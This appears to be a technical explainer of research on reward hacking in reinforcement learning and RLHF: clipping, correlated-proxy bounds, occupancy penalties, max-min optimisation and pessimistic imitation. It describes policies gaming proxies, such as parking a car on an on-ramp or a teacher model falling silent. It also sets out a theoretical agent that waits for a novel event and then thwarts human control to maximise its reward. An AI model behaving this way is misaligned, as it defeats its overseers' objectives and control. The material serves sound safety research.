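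In the one-in-a-million example, clipping scores at a low ceiling of 5 means the bad response takes over at β = 0.36 instead of 1.45. In the version where 1% of responses are good and score 15, clipping gives the good and bad responses the same score, so optimisation can no longer favour the bad response over the good ones. At β = 1, this cuts the bad response's share from 1.5% to 0.006%, but it also cuts the good responses' share from 98.5% to 60%. If the good responses had scored below the ceiling, optimisation would still have favoured the bad response over them at a small enough β.

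Experiments suggest that the effect of bounding the reward depends on how it is bounded. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare its answers with those of the supervised starting model. With unmodified rewards, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.1%. Clipping each reward to within one standard deviation of a running mean gave 0%, probably because the ceiling rose along with the scores. The win rate was 70.8% when they subtracted a reference response's score from the response's score and passed the difference through a logistic function, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. In separate runs, a lower fixed ceiling also reduced reward hacking. Fu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to more stable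 training of PPO's value estimates, so the results do not isolate the effect of tails.

The bound must also apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the policy's mean reward and then subtracts the KL penalty. If individual rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its mean reward enough to get nearly the full bounded benefit while barely diverging from the reference policy. Every near-optimal policy then stays close to the reference, and its true reward hardly improves.

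Kwa and colleagues' main reservation about clipping is that large rewards are sometimes real. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1 without apparent harm. According to the blog post, heavy tails should become more likely as training moves to open-ended tasks with real-world outcomes. In its examples, an agent rewarded for its wealth might hack its bank account, and a model might manipulate a judge with an unbounded scale into writing down an enormous number. Clipping would remove the incentive to obtain the enormous number, but the developer would have to know which large rewards were genuine to avoid clipping those too.

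## Correlated rewards and behaviour over many steps

Clipping works well only if the developer knows which large rewards are genuine. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead assumes that the learned reward correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's ordinary behaviour. Its theorem doesn't require either reward to be bounded, and its only condition on the tails is finite variance. The theorem also covers policies that act over many steps, where penalizing each action separately can fail for another reason.

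### Correlation under the reference policy

Let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards under the reference policy. Subtract each reward's mean under that policy and divide by its standard deviation, which gives the standardised rewards Z and Ẑ. Their correlation is

ρ = E_ref[Z · Ẑ].

Laidlaw and colleagues call the learned reward a correlated proxy if ρ is positive. (They write r for the correlation, but here r is the true reward.) They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy fails the no-harm standard, and they call a proxy hackable if a policy that maximises it fails that standard. The correlation condition excludes rewards that nobody would have chosen as a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward. Maximising that reward does harm, but they don't count it as hacking.

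The medicine example from earlier meets the condition with ρ = 0.60. The first version of the one-in-a-million example does not, because its learned reward is high exactly where its true reward is low, so ρ = −1. But a high correlation doesn't make a proxy safe to maximise. In the version where 1% of responses are good and score 15, the correlation is 0.9999, yet the policy that maximises the learned reward still always gives the bad response.

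*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an older and much stricter definition. Two rewards are unhackable if there is no pair of policies where one reward is higher for the first policy and the other is higher for the second. Raising an unhackable proxy can therefore never lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also clean a room with some probability, this proxy is hackable too, because it ranks cleaning the attic half the time (true value 0.5) above always cleaning the kitchen (true value 1).

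Skalse and colleagues prove that this failure is general. A policy's mean reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If two linear functions don't increase in the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. So on any set of policies with volume, meaning it contains every small variation on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies with a nearly maximal proxy reward doesn't help, because that set also has volume. The set of policies within a fixed KL divergence of a language model has volume too, so a KL limit cannot make an imperfect reward unhackable. For a finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist.

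Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some excellent policy scores badly on it, even if training would never find that policy. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* compares policies with the reference policy instead of comparing every pair of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this newer definition because the older one is arguably too strict, and includes a proof that its repaired proxy is not hackable under the newer definition.

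### The theorem and what it certifies

Let Ĵ(π) be a policy's mean learned reward, as J(π) is its mean true reward. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues states that

[J(π) − J(π_ref)]/σ ≥ (1/ρ) · {[Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_ref)]/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)}.

The left-hand side is the gain in true reward, in standard deviations. The first term in the braces, which we can call g, is the gain in learned reward, also in standard deviations. The last term is a deduction for the part of that gain that may be error. The deduction grows with the chi-squared divergence, defined here as the coverage coefficient minus 1, without the factor of ½ that Huang and colleagues use. The theorem requires that the policy never does anything the reference policy has zero probability of doing.

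The proof splits the standardised learned reward into ρZ, the part that the true reward predicts, and a remainder u. Under the reference policy, u has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². Changing the policy multiplies probabilities by the ratio w, so the mean of u becomes E_ref[(w − 1) · u]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(χ² · (1 − ρ²)). Since g equals ρ times the gain in true reward plus the mean of u, ρ times the gain is at least g − √(χ² · (1 − ρ²)). Dividing by ρ gives the theorem.

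With ρ = 0.8, the factor √(1 − ρ²) is 0.6. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, the learned reward must therefore rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem certifies any true gain. A rise of 0.9 certifies a gain of (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. The general condition is

g > √((1 − ρ²) · χ²).

Again by Cauchy–Schwarz, the learned reward can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations, so the largest gain the theorem could certify in this case is 0.5. For the theorem to certify any gain, the learned reward would have to rise by at least 87% of that maximum at ρ = 0.5, and by at least 14% at ρ = 0.99.

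In the medicine example, the theorem separates the good setting of β from the bad ones. The table applies it to the KL-regularised optima.

| β | Rise in learned reward (standard deviations) | Deduction | Certified change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | at least +0.035 | +0.040 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.65 | at least −0.185 | −0.167 |
| 0.5 | 4.95 | 6.83 | at least −1.59 | −1.32 |

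A developer can build the deduction into training by maximising

Ĵ(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̂√(1 − ρ²).

The reference policy has zero divergence, so the optimal policy does at least as well as the reference on this objective, and its certified change in true reward is at least zero. This restores the no-harm guarantee for every true reward with the stated correlation. Knowing a lower bound on ρ is enough, because a higher correlation only shrinks the deduction.

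The guarantee against harm does not promise an improvement. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but no policy gets a positive bound. This happens because some of the variation in reward is outside the policy's control, such as when some prompts are easier than others. In RLHF, we can remove this variation from the analysis by subtracting from each reward its mean under the reference policy on each prompt, which leaves every policy's gain over the reference unchanged. If the rewards still correlate positively afterwards, a small shift of probability towards higher-scoring responses raises the learned reward by the full √χ² and always certifies a gain. The subtraction also helps check whether the rewards agree on responses to the same prompt, since two rewards can correlate strongly across prompts because both are higher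 on easy ones, even if they rank the responses to each prompt in opposite orders.

### Why the correlation is hard to verify

Nobody can compute ρ without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues show that ρ is at least 1 − ε if the reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance. But computing that error also requires the true reward. A developer could treat careful human ratings as the truth and estimate the correlation from a sample. This would be reasonable for moderate values of ρ and policies close to the reference.

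The estimate is much less useful against rare errors. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9999, a sample of 10,000 reference responses has a 99% chance of missing the one-in-a-million bad response. When the sample misses it, the measured correlation is exactly 1, the formula sets λ to zero, and training maximises the learned reward by always giving the bad response. An error of 0.0001 in ρ is therefore enough to lose the guarantee. With the correct correlation, the optimum gives the bad response about 0.25% of the time and has a mean true reward of 14.96, against 0.15 for the reference policy.

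Even with the correct penalty, the bad response becomes about 2,500 times as common as before. The theorem bounds the average true reward, so it does not separately limit any specific harm.

### Small changes in action, large changes in state

For a policy that acts over many steps, the correlation and the chi-squared divergence in Theorem 5.1 apply to its occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that it visits. Later steps may count for less. With a discount factor γ below 1, the occupancy of state s and action a is

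μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[Σ_t γᵗ · 1{s_t = s, a_t = a}],

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at time t. A penalty on action distributions instead compares what the two policies would do in each state that the trained policy reaches. It doesn't compare how often they reach that state.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the policy controls insulin doses. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, but the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at a typical step, so the two action distributions look similar. But the small reductions accumulate, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

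Their Theorem A.5 shows that this can defeat almost any action-level penalty. The proof uses an environment with four states. The table gives the rewards and occupancies for ρ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference occupancy | Occupancy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 5% | 6.7% |

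The only choice that matters is when to leave state 3 for state 4, from which there is no return. The reference policy leaves with a probability of 1% at each step, and the trained policy doubles this to 2%. This raises the proxy reward by 0.033 and lowers the true reward by the same amount. But the mean KL divergence between the action distributions is only 0.00013 nats per step, so even with β = 100 the KL penalty would subtract 0.013. If γ moves closer to 1 and the probability of leaving shrinks with it, the gain in proxy reward stays about the same and the mean divergence goes to zero.

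Every policy that raises the proxy in this environment lowers the true reward, so the penalised optimum is also worse than the reference. The occupancy-based theorem correctly does not guarantee an improvement here. The chi-squared divergence between the two distributions of states is 0.011, which makes the deduction 0.063, well above the proxy's rise of 0.033.

The result holds for KL, chi-squared and every other f-divergence (a measure that averages some convex function of the probability ratio), however the developer scales the penalty. But the environment in the proof depends on the penalty the developer has already fixed, so the result rules out only a general guarantee. A well-chosen coefficient may still work in a particular environment.

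### Single-turn chat and agents

In single-turn chat, where each episode is one prompt and one response, the two kinds of penalty coincide. The policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so the ratio between two policies' occupancies is the ratio between their response probabilities. The two penalties also coincide for KL if we treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, provided that the penalty sums over tokens instead of averaging. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so a difference in the states reached always comes from differences in earlier actions.

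Agents do not generally meet these conditions. Replies from users and tools are partly random, and many different sequences of actions can leave a file system in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore expect the two penalties to diverge as developers train language models in multi-turn conversations and with tools.

How much this matters depends on the form of the penalty. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence summed over an episode is at least as large as the KL divergence between the corresponding occupancy measures. A summed penalty therefore still limits drift in the states reached, although KL constrains rare events only weakly. A penalty averaged over steps does not limit this drift in long episodes. Chi-squared penalties on single actions have a further problem because probability ratios multiply across steps. If each of 100 independent steps has a coverage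 coefficient of 1.1, the coefficient for the whole sequence is about 13,800.

### Experiments in five environments

Occupancy measures have no convenient formula in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the trained policy's occupancy measure to the reference policy's. They train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the two policies' states and actions. A perfect discriminator's log-odds equal the log of this ratio. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), subtracts a penalty based on the estimated ratio from each reward and then updates the policy with PPO.

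They tested it on four control problems besides RLHF:

- In the traffic simulator, the true reward is a short mean commute and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. A policy that maximises the proxy parks a car on the on-ramp, so that traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars behind it wait forever.
- In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost.
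- The third problem is the insulin task.
- The fourth is a small gridworld where a robot should water tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, at the best coefficient for each type of penalty. Higher is better throughout.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
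|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
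| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy in every environment. The glucose results support the theory best. There, neither action-level penalty beat the reference policy, while the state-action chi-squared penalty recovered most of the improvement available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the action-level penalties ended within about one standard deviation of the reference, and every occupancy penalty did better. The traffic results are less clear, since the state-only chi-squared penalty did much worse than the action-level chi-squared penalty.

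In the glucose task, the choice between actions and occupancies made a larger difference than the choice between KL and chi-squared. With state-action occupancies, the scores were −48.9 for KL and −47.6 for chi-squared. With actions, both scores were about −74.

Choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which a real developer would not have. In each of the four control problems, the best chi-squared occupancy penalty used λ = 0.2σ̂. The theorem prescribes that value for a correlation of 0.98, so at any lower correlation it would not have guaranteed these results in advance. The experiments support a weaker claim than the theorem's, that occupancy penalties can work when tuned well.

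ORPO's estimate of the divergence also leaves out some of the ratios that count towards the divergence in the theorem. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues drop the most extreme 1% of estimated ratios at each end before averaging. If a policy reaches a one-in-a-million state 0.5% of the time, that state alone adds about 25 to the chi-squared divergence, but the trimmed average may omit it entirely. A developer who used this estimate to check the theorem's condition could certify a harmful policy.

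The RLHF experiment used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a proxy reward model with 70 million. Its "true" reward came from a larger reward model with eight billion parameters, not from human judgement. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on this reward as a benchmark because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack it too. The improvement from 16.37 to 16.94 is therefore an increase in the larger model's score, and people might not have judged the results to be better.

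The gap between the chi-squared and KL penalties, 16.94 against 16.81, is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The penalties differ more noticeably in reliability. When GPT-4o-mini compared answers with the reference policy's, the win rates over the five seeds ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% for chi-squared and from 11.9% to 53.8% for KL, because one KL run ended in reward hacking. Chi-squared also beat the reference's score at five of the nine coefficients tested, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so at only two, 0.025 and 0.08. χPO showed a similar tolerance in the summarisation experiment.

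### Optimising against the worst correlated reward

Theorem 5.1's lower bound on the true reward may be lower than the worst case that correlation ρ allows. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) computes that worst case exactly. It treats training as a game in which the policy maximises the true reward and an adversary chooses the true reward function from those with a fixed mean, variance and correlation with the proxy under the reference policy.

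The adversary's best choice has a closed form. Any standardised true reward with correlation ρ is

Z = ρẐ + √(1 − ρ²) · U,

where U has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with Ẑ under the reference policy. The adversary controls only U. Its best move is to make U low where the policy has raised probabilities by more than the proxy reward accounts for, and high where it has lowered them. The resulting change in true reward, in standard deviations, is

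ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²).

The second square root measures how much of the change in behaviour is unrelated to the proxy. If the policy raises every probability ratio exactly in proportion to the proxy reward, then χ² = g² and the adversary has nothing to exploit.

At ρ = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the two results compare as follows.

| Rise in proxy (g) | Theorem 5.1's lower bound | Exact worst case |
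|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.375 | −0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

Both change sign at the same point, because rearranging the exact formula gives g > √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), the condition from Theorem 5.1. The two approaches therefore certify the same policies as harmless, but they differ in how much gain they certify, and hence in which policy they rank highest. In the medicine example, the exact formula gives changes of +0.040 at β = 2 and −0.167 at β = 1. These match the actual changes because, with three responses, only two true rewards satisfy the adversary's constraints, and the actual one is the worse of the two.

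Liu, Sun and Zheng turn the formula into an algorithm, Max-Min, which estimates its terms from samples and updates the policy with PPO. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. In traffic control, the features might be commute time, speed and the distance between cars. This assumption stops the adversary from choosing implausible rewards, and its weights indicate which features a policy neglects.

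They also found that, in practice, ORPO's discriminator received too few updates in each round of training to give good estimates, so the trained policy still visited states that the reference policy never reached. The theorem doesn't cover such states, and in the max-min game the adversary can make their reward arbitrarily low. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case reward. But accurate estimates require many samples. The error bound that Liu, Sun and Zheng prove for the occupancy ratio falls with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many.

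They tested the algorithms in the same five environments, again with five seeds. Max-Min had the best general worst-case reward, and the feature-based version had the best worst case among rewards built from the features it knew. Both stayed competitive with ORPO on the true reward. Max-Min's result is not surprising, since it optimises worst-case reward. In a fairer test, they drew 1,000 random rewards at each of several correlation levels for the traffic and pandemic environments, and scored the trained policies on all of them. Max-Min had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The feature-based version did best at some levels but did worse when the true reward depended on features missing from its training. In the RLHF environment, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward and had a lower worst-case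 reward than Max-Min.

This method also has to assume a value for the correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng write that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both RLHF and the gridworld. Unlike the tuning of ORPO, this search doesn't use the true reward. But it also doesn't measure how well the proxy and true rewards correlate, so the real correlation could be lower than the chosen value, which would make the certified worst case too optimistic.

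Rare behaviour is also still hard to detect. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the discriminators detected no visits to states outside the reference policy's range for any method. Liu, Sun and Zheng caution that the discriminators may have been undertrained or unable to recognise rare events, and leave more reliable detection as an open problem.

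## When the reference policy is only an imitation of trusted behaviour

The results so far measure how far training moves a policy from the reference policy. For a language model, that reference is a network trained to imitate people, and any reason to trust it comes from the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy trained with a KL penalty can stay close to the imitation and still do things those people would never do.

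### Closeness to the imitator and closeness to the people

Write τ for the trusted policy, meaning the behaviour of the people whose text or actions the reference policy learned from. Training a model to predict human text lowers KL(τ ‖ π_ref). *Math for AI safety* explains why: *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the average prediction loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of human writing, which the model cannot change. Reinforcement learning then limits KL(π ‖ π_ref). But a developer who trusts the people wants KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, and that quantity has a second part:

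KL(π ‖ τ) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) + E_π[log(π_ref(y)/τ(y))].

The last term measures how much the imitator overstates the people's probabilities, averaged over the trained policy's responses. The imitator's prediction loss is instead averaged over the people's responses, so training does little to limit overstatement on responses that the people never produce.

Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this with a coin. Suppose the trusted person always shows tails, and the imitator shows heads 1% of the time. The imitator is very accurate, with KL(τ ‖ π_ref) = −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A trained policy that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, because KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0. Yet KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite, because the policy sometimes shows heads and the person never does. The same construction works however small we require the first two divergences to be.

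An infinite divergence is not alarming by itself, since the policy still shows heads only 1% of the time. It becomes a problem when heads earns a high reward, because training can raise the probability of heads to 50% with a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats from the imitator, or to 100% with 4.6 nats. If the imitator instead assigned a probability of one in a million to something that people never do, its prediction loss would rise by a millionth of a nat, which no realistic evaluation could detect.

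Better guarantees for imitation do not close this gap if they bound the same divergence. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) proves that standard learners get close to the best available model over whole sequences, with an estimation error that shrinks with more demonstrations. The theorem bounds the divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator, so it does not rule out the error in the coin example.

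### Description length and the Bayesian imitator

One could hope that a sufficiently careful imitator would give negligible probability to dangerous behaviour. Cohen and colleagues test this hope on an idealised imitator, using a measure of simplicity called description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. An object's description length, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A million repetitions of the letter "a" have a short description, but a million random coin flips almost certainly don't, because a program would have to list them.

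A Bayesian imitator starts with many candidate models of the person and gives each one a prior weight. After each action the person takes, it multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions. In Solomonoff induction, the version that Cohen and colleagues study, the candidates include every computable model, and a program ℓ bits long has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). No computer can run this procedure exactly, but it is a standard idealisation of open-minded prediction that favours simple explanations.

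### Why switching to reward-seeking has a bounded cost

Theorem 1 concerns the first time some event E happens. An event can be any property of the history so far. Cohen and colleagues give the example that the next action is likely to send an email to the White House.

Take any program in the imitator's list. We can write a second program that behaves identically until E happens, and from then on searches for a policy with an expected reward above some target v and follows it. The extra instructions must describe the event, the reward function and the target. Their total length is

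Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(v · ξ) + d bits,

where U is the reward function, ξ is the probability that the Bayesian mixture gave to the history so far, and d is the length of some fixed code for the search.

Because the second program is at most Δ bits longer, its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first program's. Both programs made the same predictions until now, so the data have not changed this ratio. The same construction works for every program in the list, so when E happens, programs that switch to reward-seeking hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

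Let π* be the reward-seeking policy. Since the imitator averages over its models, it gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π* gives it:

π_ref(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π*(actions).

The log of the ratio π*/π_ref can then never exceed Δ ln 2, and so neither can its average, the KL divergence. Switching to π* costs at most 0.69Δ nats. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies, which makes its bound about twice as loose.)

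This bound does not depend on the length of the episode or on how the trusted people would have behaved after E. If Δ is 100 bits, the bound is about 69 nats, whether the policy acts for a thousand steps or a billion after the switch. It holds even if none of the trusted people would ever have sought the reward in this way.

Some terms in Δ are clearly small. For example, a reward function that adds up the agent's observed rewards has a very short program. The term K(v · ξ) can also be kept small, even though the probability of a long history is a tiny and complicated number, because we can choose v to make the product simple. To set v within 1% of the best achievable value, the program needs about 7 bits of precision, plus the bits needed to write the exponent. For a history with probability about 2^-1,000,000, the exponent takes about 20 bits, and marking where each number ends takes a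 few more.

The size of the fixed code, d, is harder to judge. Cohen and colleagues describe it as small, covering a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. If the whole description took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, far above the budgets of 6 to 20 nats in the experiments described so far. The theorem proves that a budget above the bound allows near-maximal reward, since the best policy within the budget earns at least as much as π*. It therefore does not prove that budgets as tight as those in the experiments fail.

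The claim that near-maximal reward is dangerous is a separate premise. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that acts in the real world, can secure the maximum reward permanently only by thwarting human control and setting its own reward, and is capable enough to find this strategy. Under these assumptions, a KL budget above the bound permits a catastrophe. If the highest-reward policy is harmless, the same theorem is encouraging, because it means the agent can get near-maximal reward with little KL divergence from the reference policy.

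The agent also does not have to switch immediately. The KL divergence over an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so a policy adds nothing to it while copying the imitator. The agent can wait for a simple event that has never happened before, then use all the divergence it is allowed on the switch.

### Why more data helps so slowly

A larger dataset does not necessarily make a larger KL budget safe, even though additional demonstrations normally make an imitator more accurate. The argument depends only on E being new. More data helps by including more of the simple events, so that the next new event takes longer to describe.

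Cohen and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They use the arrival of a particular time step as the event. However many steps have passed, some future step number has a short description.

Powers of two give a concrete version that doesn't require a very long wait. After a trillion steps, the next power of two is 2^40, and describing it takes about 6 bits for the exponent plus a fixed amount of code. Squaring the number of steps adds only one bit to the exponent's description, which raises the bound on the KL divergence from switching by 0.7 nats. Going from a trillion demonstrated actions to a trillion trillion would therefore justify hardly any increase in the budget on these grounds.

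The practical concern is unfamiliar situations, since nobody expects a language model to assign much probability to people becoming reward-maximisers at step 2^40. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous training datasets. An agent that acts in the world may create unfamiliar situations itself.

The link from Solomonoff induction to neural networks is the weakest part of the argument. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is unrealistic, but point out that language models train on the objective a Bayesian would choose. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, however, found that some ways of updating a language model's beliefs came close to Bayes' rule while others followed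 a learned heuristic, which often performed better on downstream tasks. A network that departs from Bayes' rule might give simple, inhuman behaviour either more or less probability than the theorem requires.

### Total budgets and per-token budgets

If a switch in behaviour adds a fixed amount of KL divergence, the total over an episode matters. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that, without discounting, penalising the divergence at every token is equivalent to penalising it over whole trajectories. The usual RLHF penalty therefore applies to the total. The risk comes from setting or reporting a limit per token, because the total divergence allowed then grows with the length of the episode.

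For example, even a limit of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats over a 100,000-token session, enough to allow a switch with a description of 1,443 bits. A fixed penalty coefficient also protects less in longer episodes if the reward accumulates at every step, because the policy incurs the penalty for the switch once and collects the extra reward for the rest of the episode.

Cohen and colleagues tested this part of the argument in an experiment with Mixtral. A teacher that was rewarded for a student's positive sentiment learned to stay silent. Episodes ended at 256 tokens, and the teacher had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats.

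The researchers built the budget into the policy. For each token, the teacher's network output changes to Mixtral's next-token scores and the share of the remaining budget to use. The software then blended the changed distribution with Mixtral's own so that the token used that share. The budget rose from zero to its final value over the first 3 million of 6 million training steps, so the policy could not start out far from Mixtral.

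The teacher's eventual drift into empty replies had the structure of the policy in the proof, adding a lot of KL divergence at the start and little afterwards. Under the 20-nat budget, the teacher also changed from double to single spacing between turns, which made room for more rewards. This change also added divergence essentially only once, but it added too much for the 10-nat budget.

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the policies on 512-token episodes with the same total divergence budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They should have become less frequent if per-token divergence determined how strange a conversation looked.

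GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts from the 256-token episodes. The table gives the share of comparisons that the less optimised policy won, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference over 10-nat policies | 84.7% ± 4.1 | 71.0% ± 5.1 |
| Reference over 20-nat policies | 88.7% ± 3.6 | 96.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat over 20-nat policies | 82.3% ± 4.3 | 85.7% ± 4.0 |

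These intervals are as wide as you'd expect from roughly 300 independent comparisons per row, so they don't reflect differences between training runs. The researchers discarded one 10-nat run, leaving six runs, so the 10-nat results describe only runs in which training raised the reward.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the policy moved further from people than from Mixtral. They doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) comparable human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, a policy that always did so would be more than 10 nats from people while within 10 nats of Mixtral. Their guess is plausible, but nobody measured the human rate, and the 10-nat policy was not reliably silent. For a policy that fell silent in only half of its conversations, the same conclusion would require a human rate below about one in two billion.

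The experiment also did not verify the link between high reward and simplicity, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In the theorem, the policy after the switch is simple because "maximise this reward" is a short instruction. In the experiment, silence is simple regardless of the reward, and it received a high total reward because many short turns with neutral scores fit into one episode. Cohen and colleagues did show that a policy can redirect a real language model towards a simple pattern while adding little KL divergence, the step that makes the theorem's bound independent of episode length.

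### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy. In the coin example, the imitator gives heads too much probability, so a policy can be close to the imitator but far from the person. If the imitator never gave any action more probability than the person does, the last term in the equation for KL(π ‖ τ) could not be positive, and any policy close to the imitator would also be close to the person.

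Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator with almost this property. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives:

π_α(a) = min over plausible models ν of ν(a).

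When the models disagree, these probabilities sum to less than one. The imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose a model with 99% of the weight predicts that the person never does X in a new situation, while a model with 1% predicts that she always does. An ordinary Bayesian imitator does X 1% of the time, and a reward-seeking policy could amplify that. With α = 0.001, the pessimistic imitator keeps both models and gives each action the lowest probability that either model assigns it. Every action gets zero, because the first model rules out X and the second rules out everything else, so the imitator asks for help every time. With α = 0.05, it drops the less likely model and acts alone without ever doing X. A smaller α gives more protection but requires more help.

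If the true demonstrator is among the imitator's models with prior weight w, and α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model stays in the plausible set forever. For a prior weight of one in a million and 99% confidence, α must be below 10⁻⁸. As long as the true model stays in the set, the lowest probability cannot exceed the demonstrator's, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that

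KL(π ‖ τ) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_α)

for every policy π. Any KL budget relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget relative to the trusted person. In particular, a policy within a finite budget never does anything to which the demonstrator gives zero probability.

With this guarantee, the KL penalty works as well as it would with a perfect reference policy, but no better. If the demonstrator does something harmful one time in a million, a KL budget of 10 nats still allows the trained policy to do it up to 76% of the time, as calculated earlier. The guarantee helps most against behaviour that people never show.

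The trained policy must also be able to decline to act, because if the imitator leaves much of its probability unassigned, there may be no policy close to it that always acts. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving unfinished episodes zero reward, so that the policy acts whenever its budget allows, and having humans take over when the policy doesn't act.

How often the imitator asks for help is an open practical question. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking is at most

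|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. A finite sum means that requests become rare, though they may never stop. Asking with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy the condition and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

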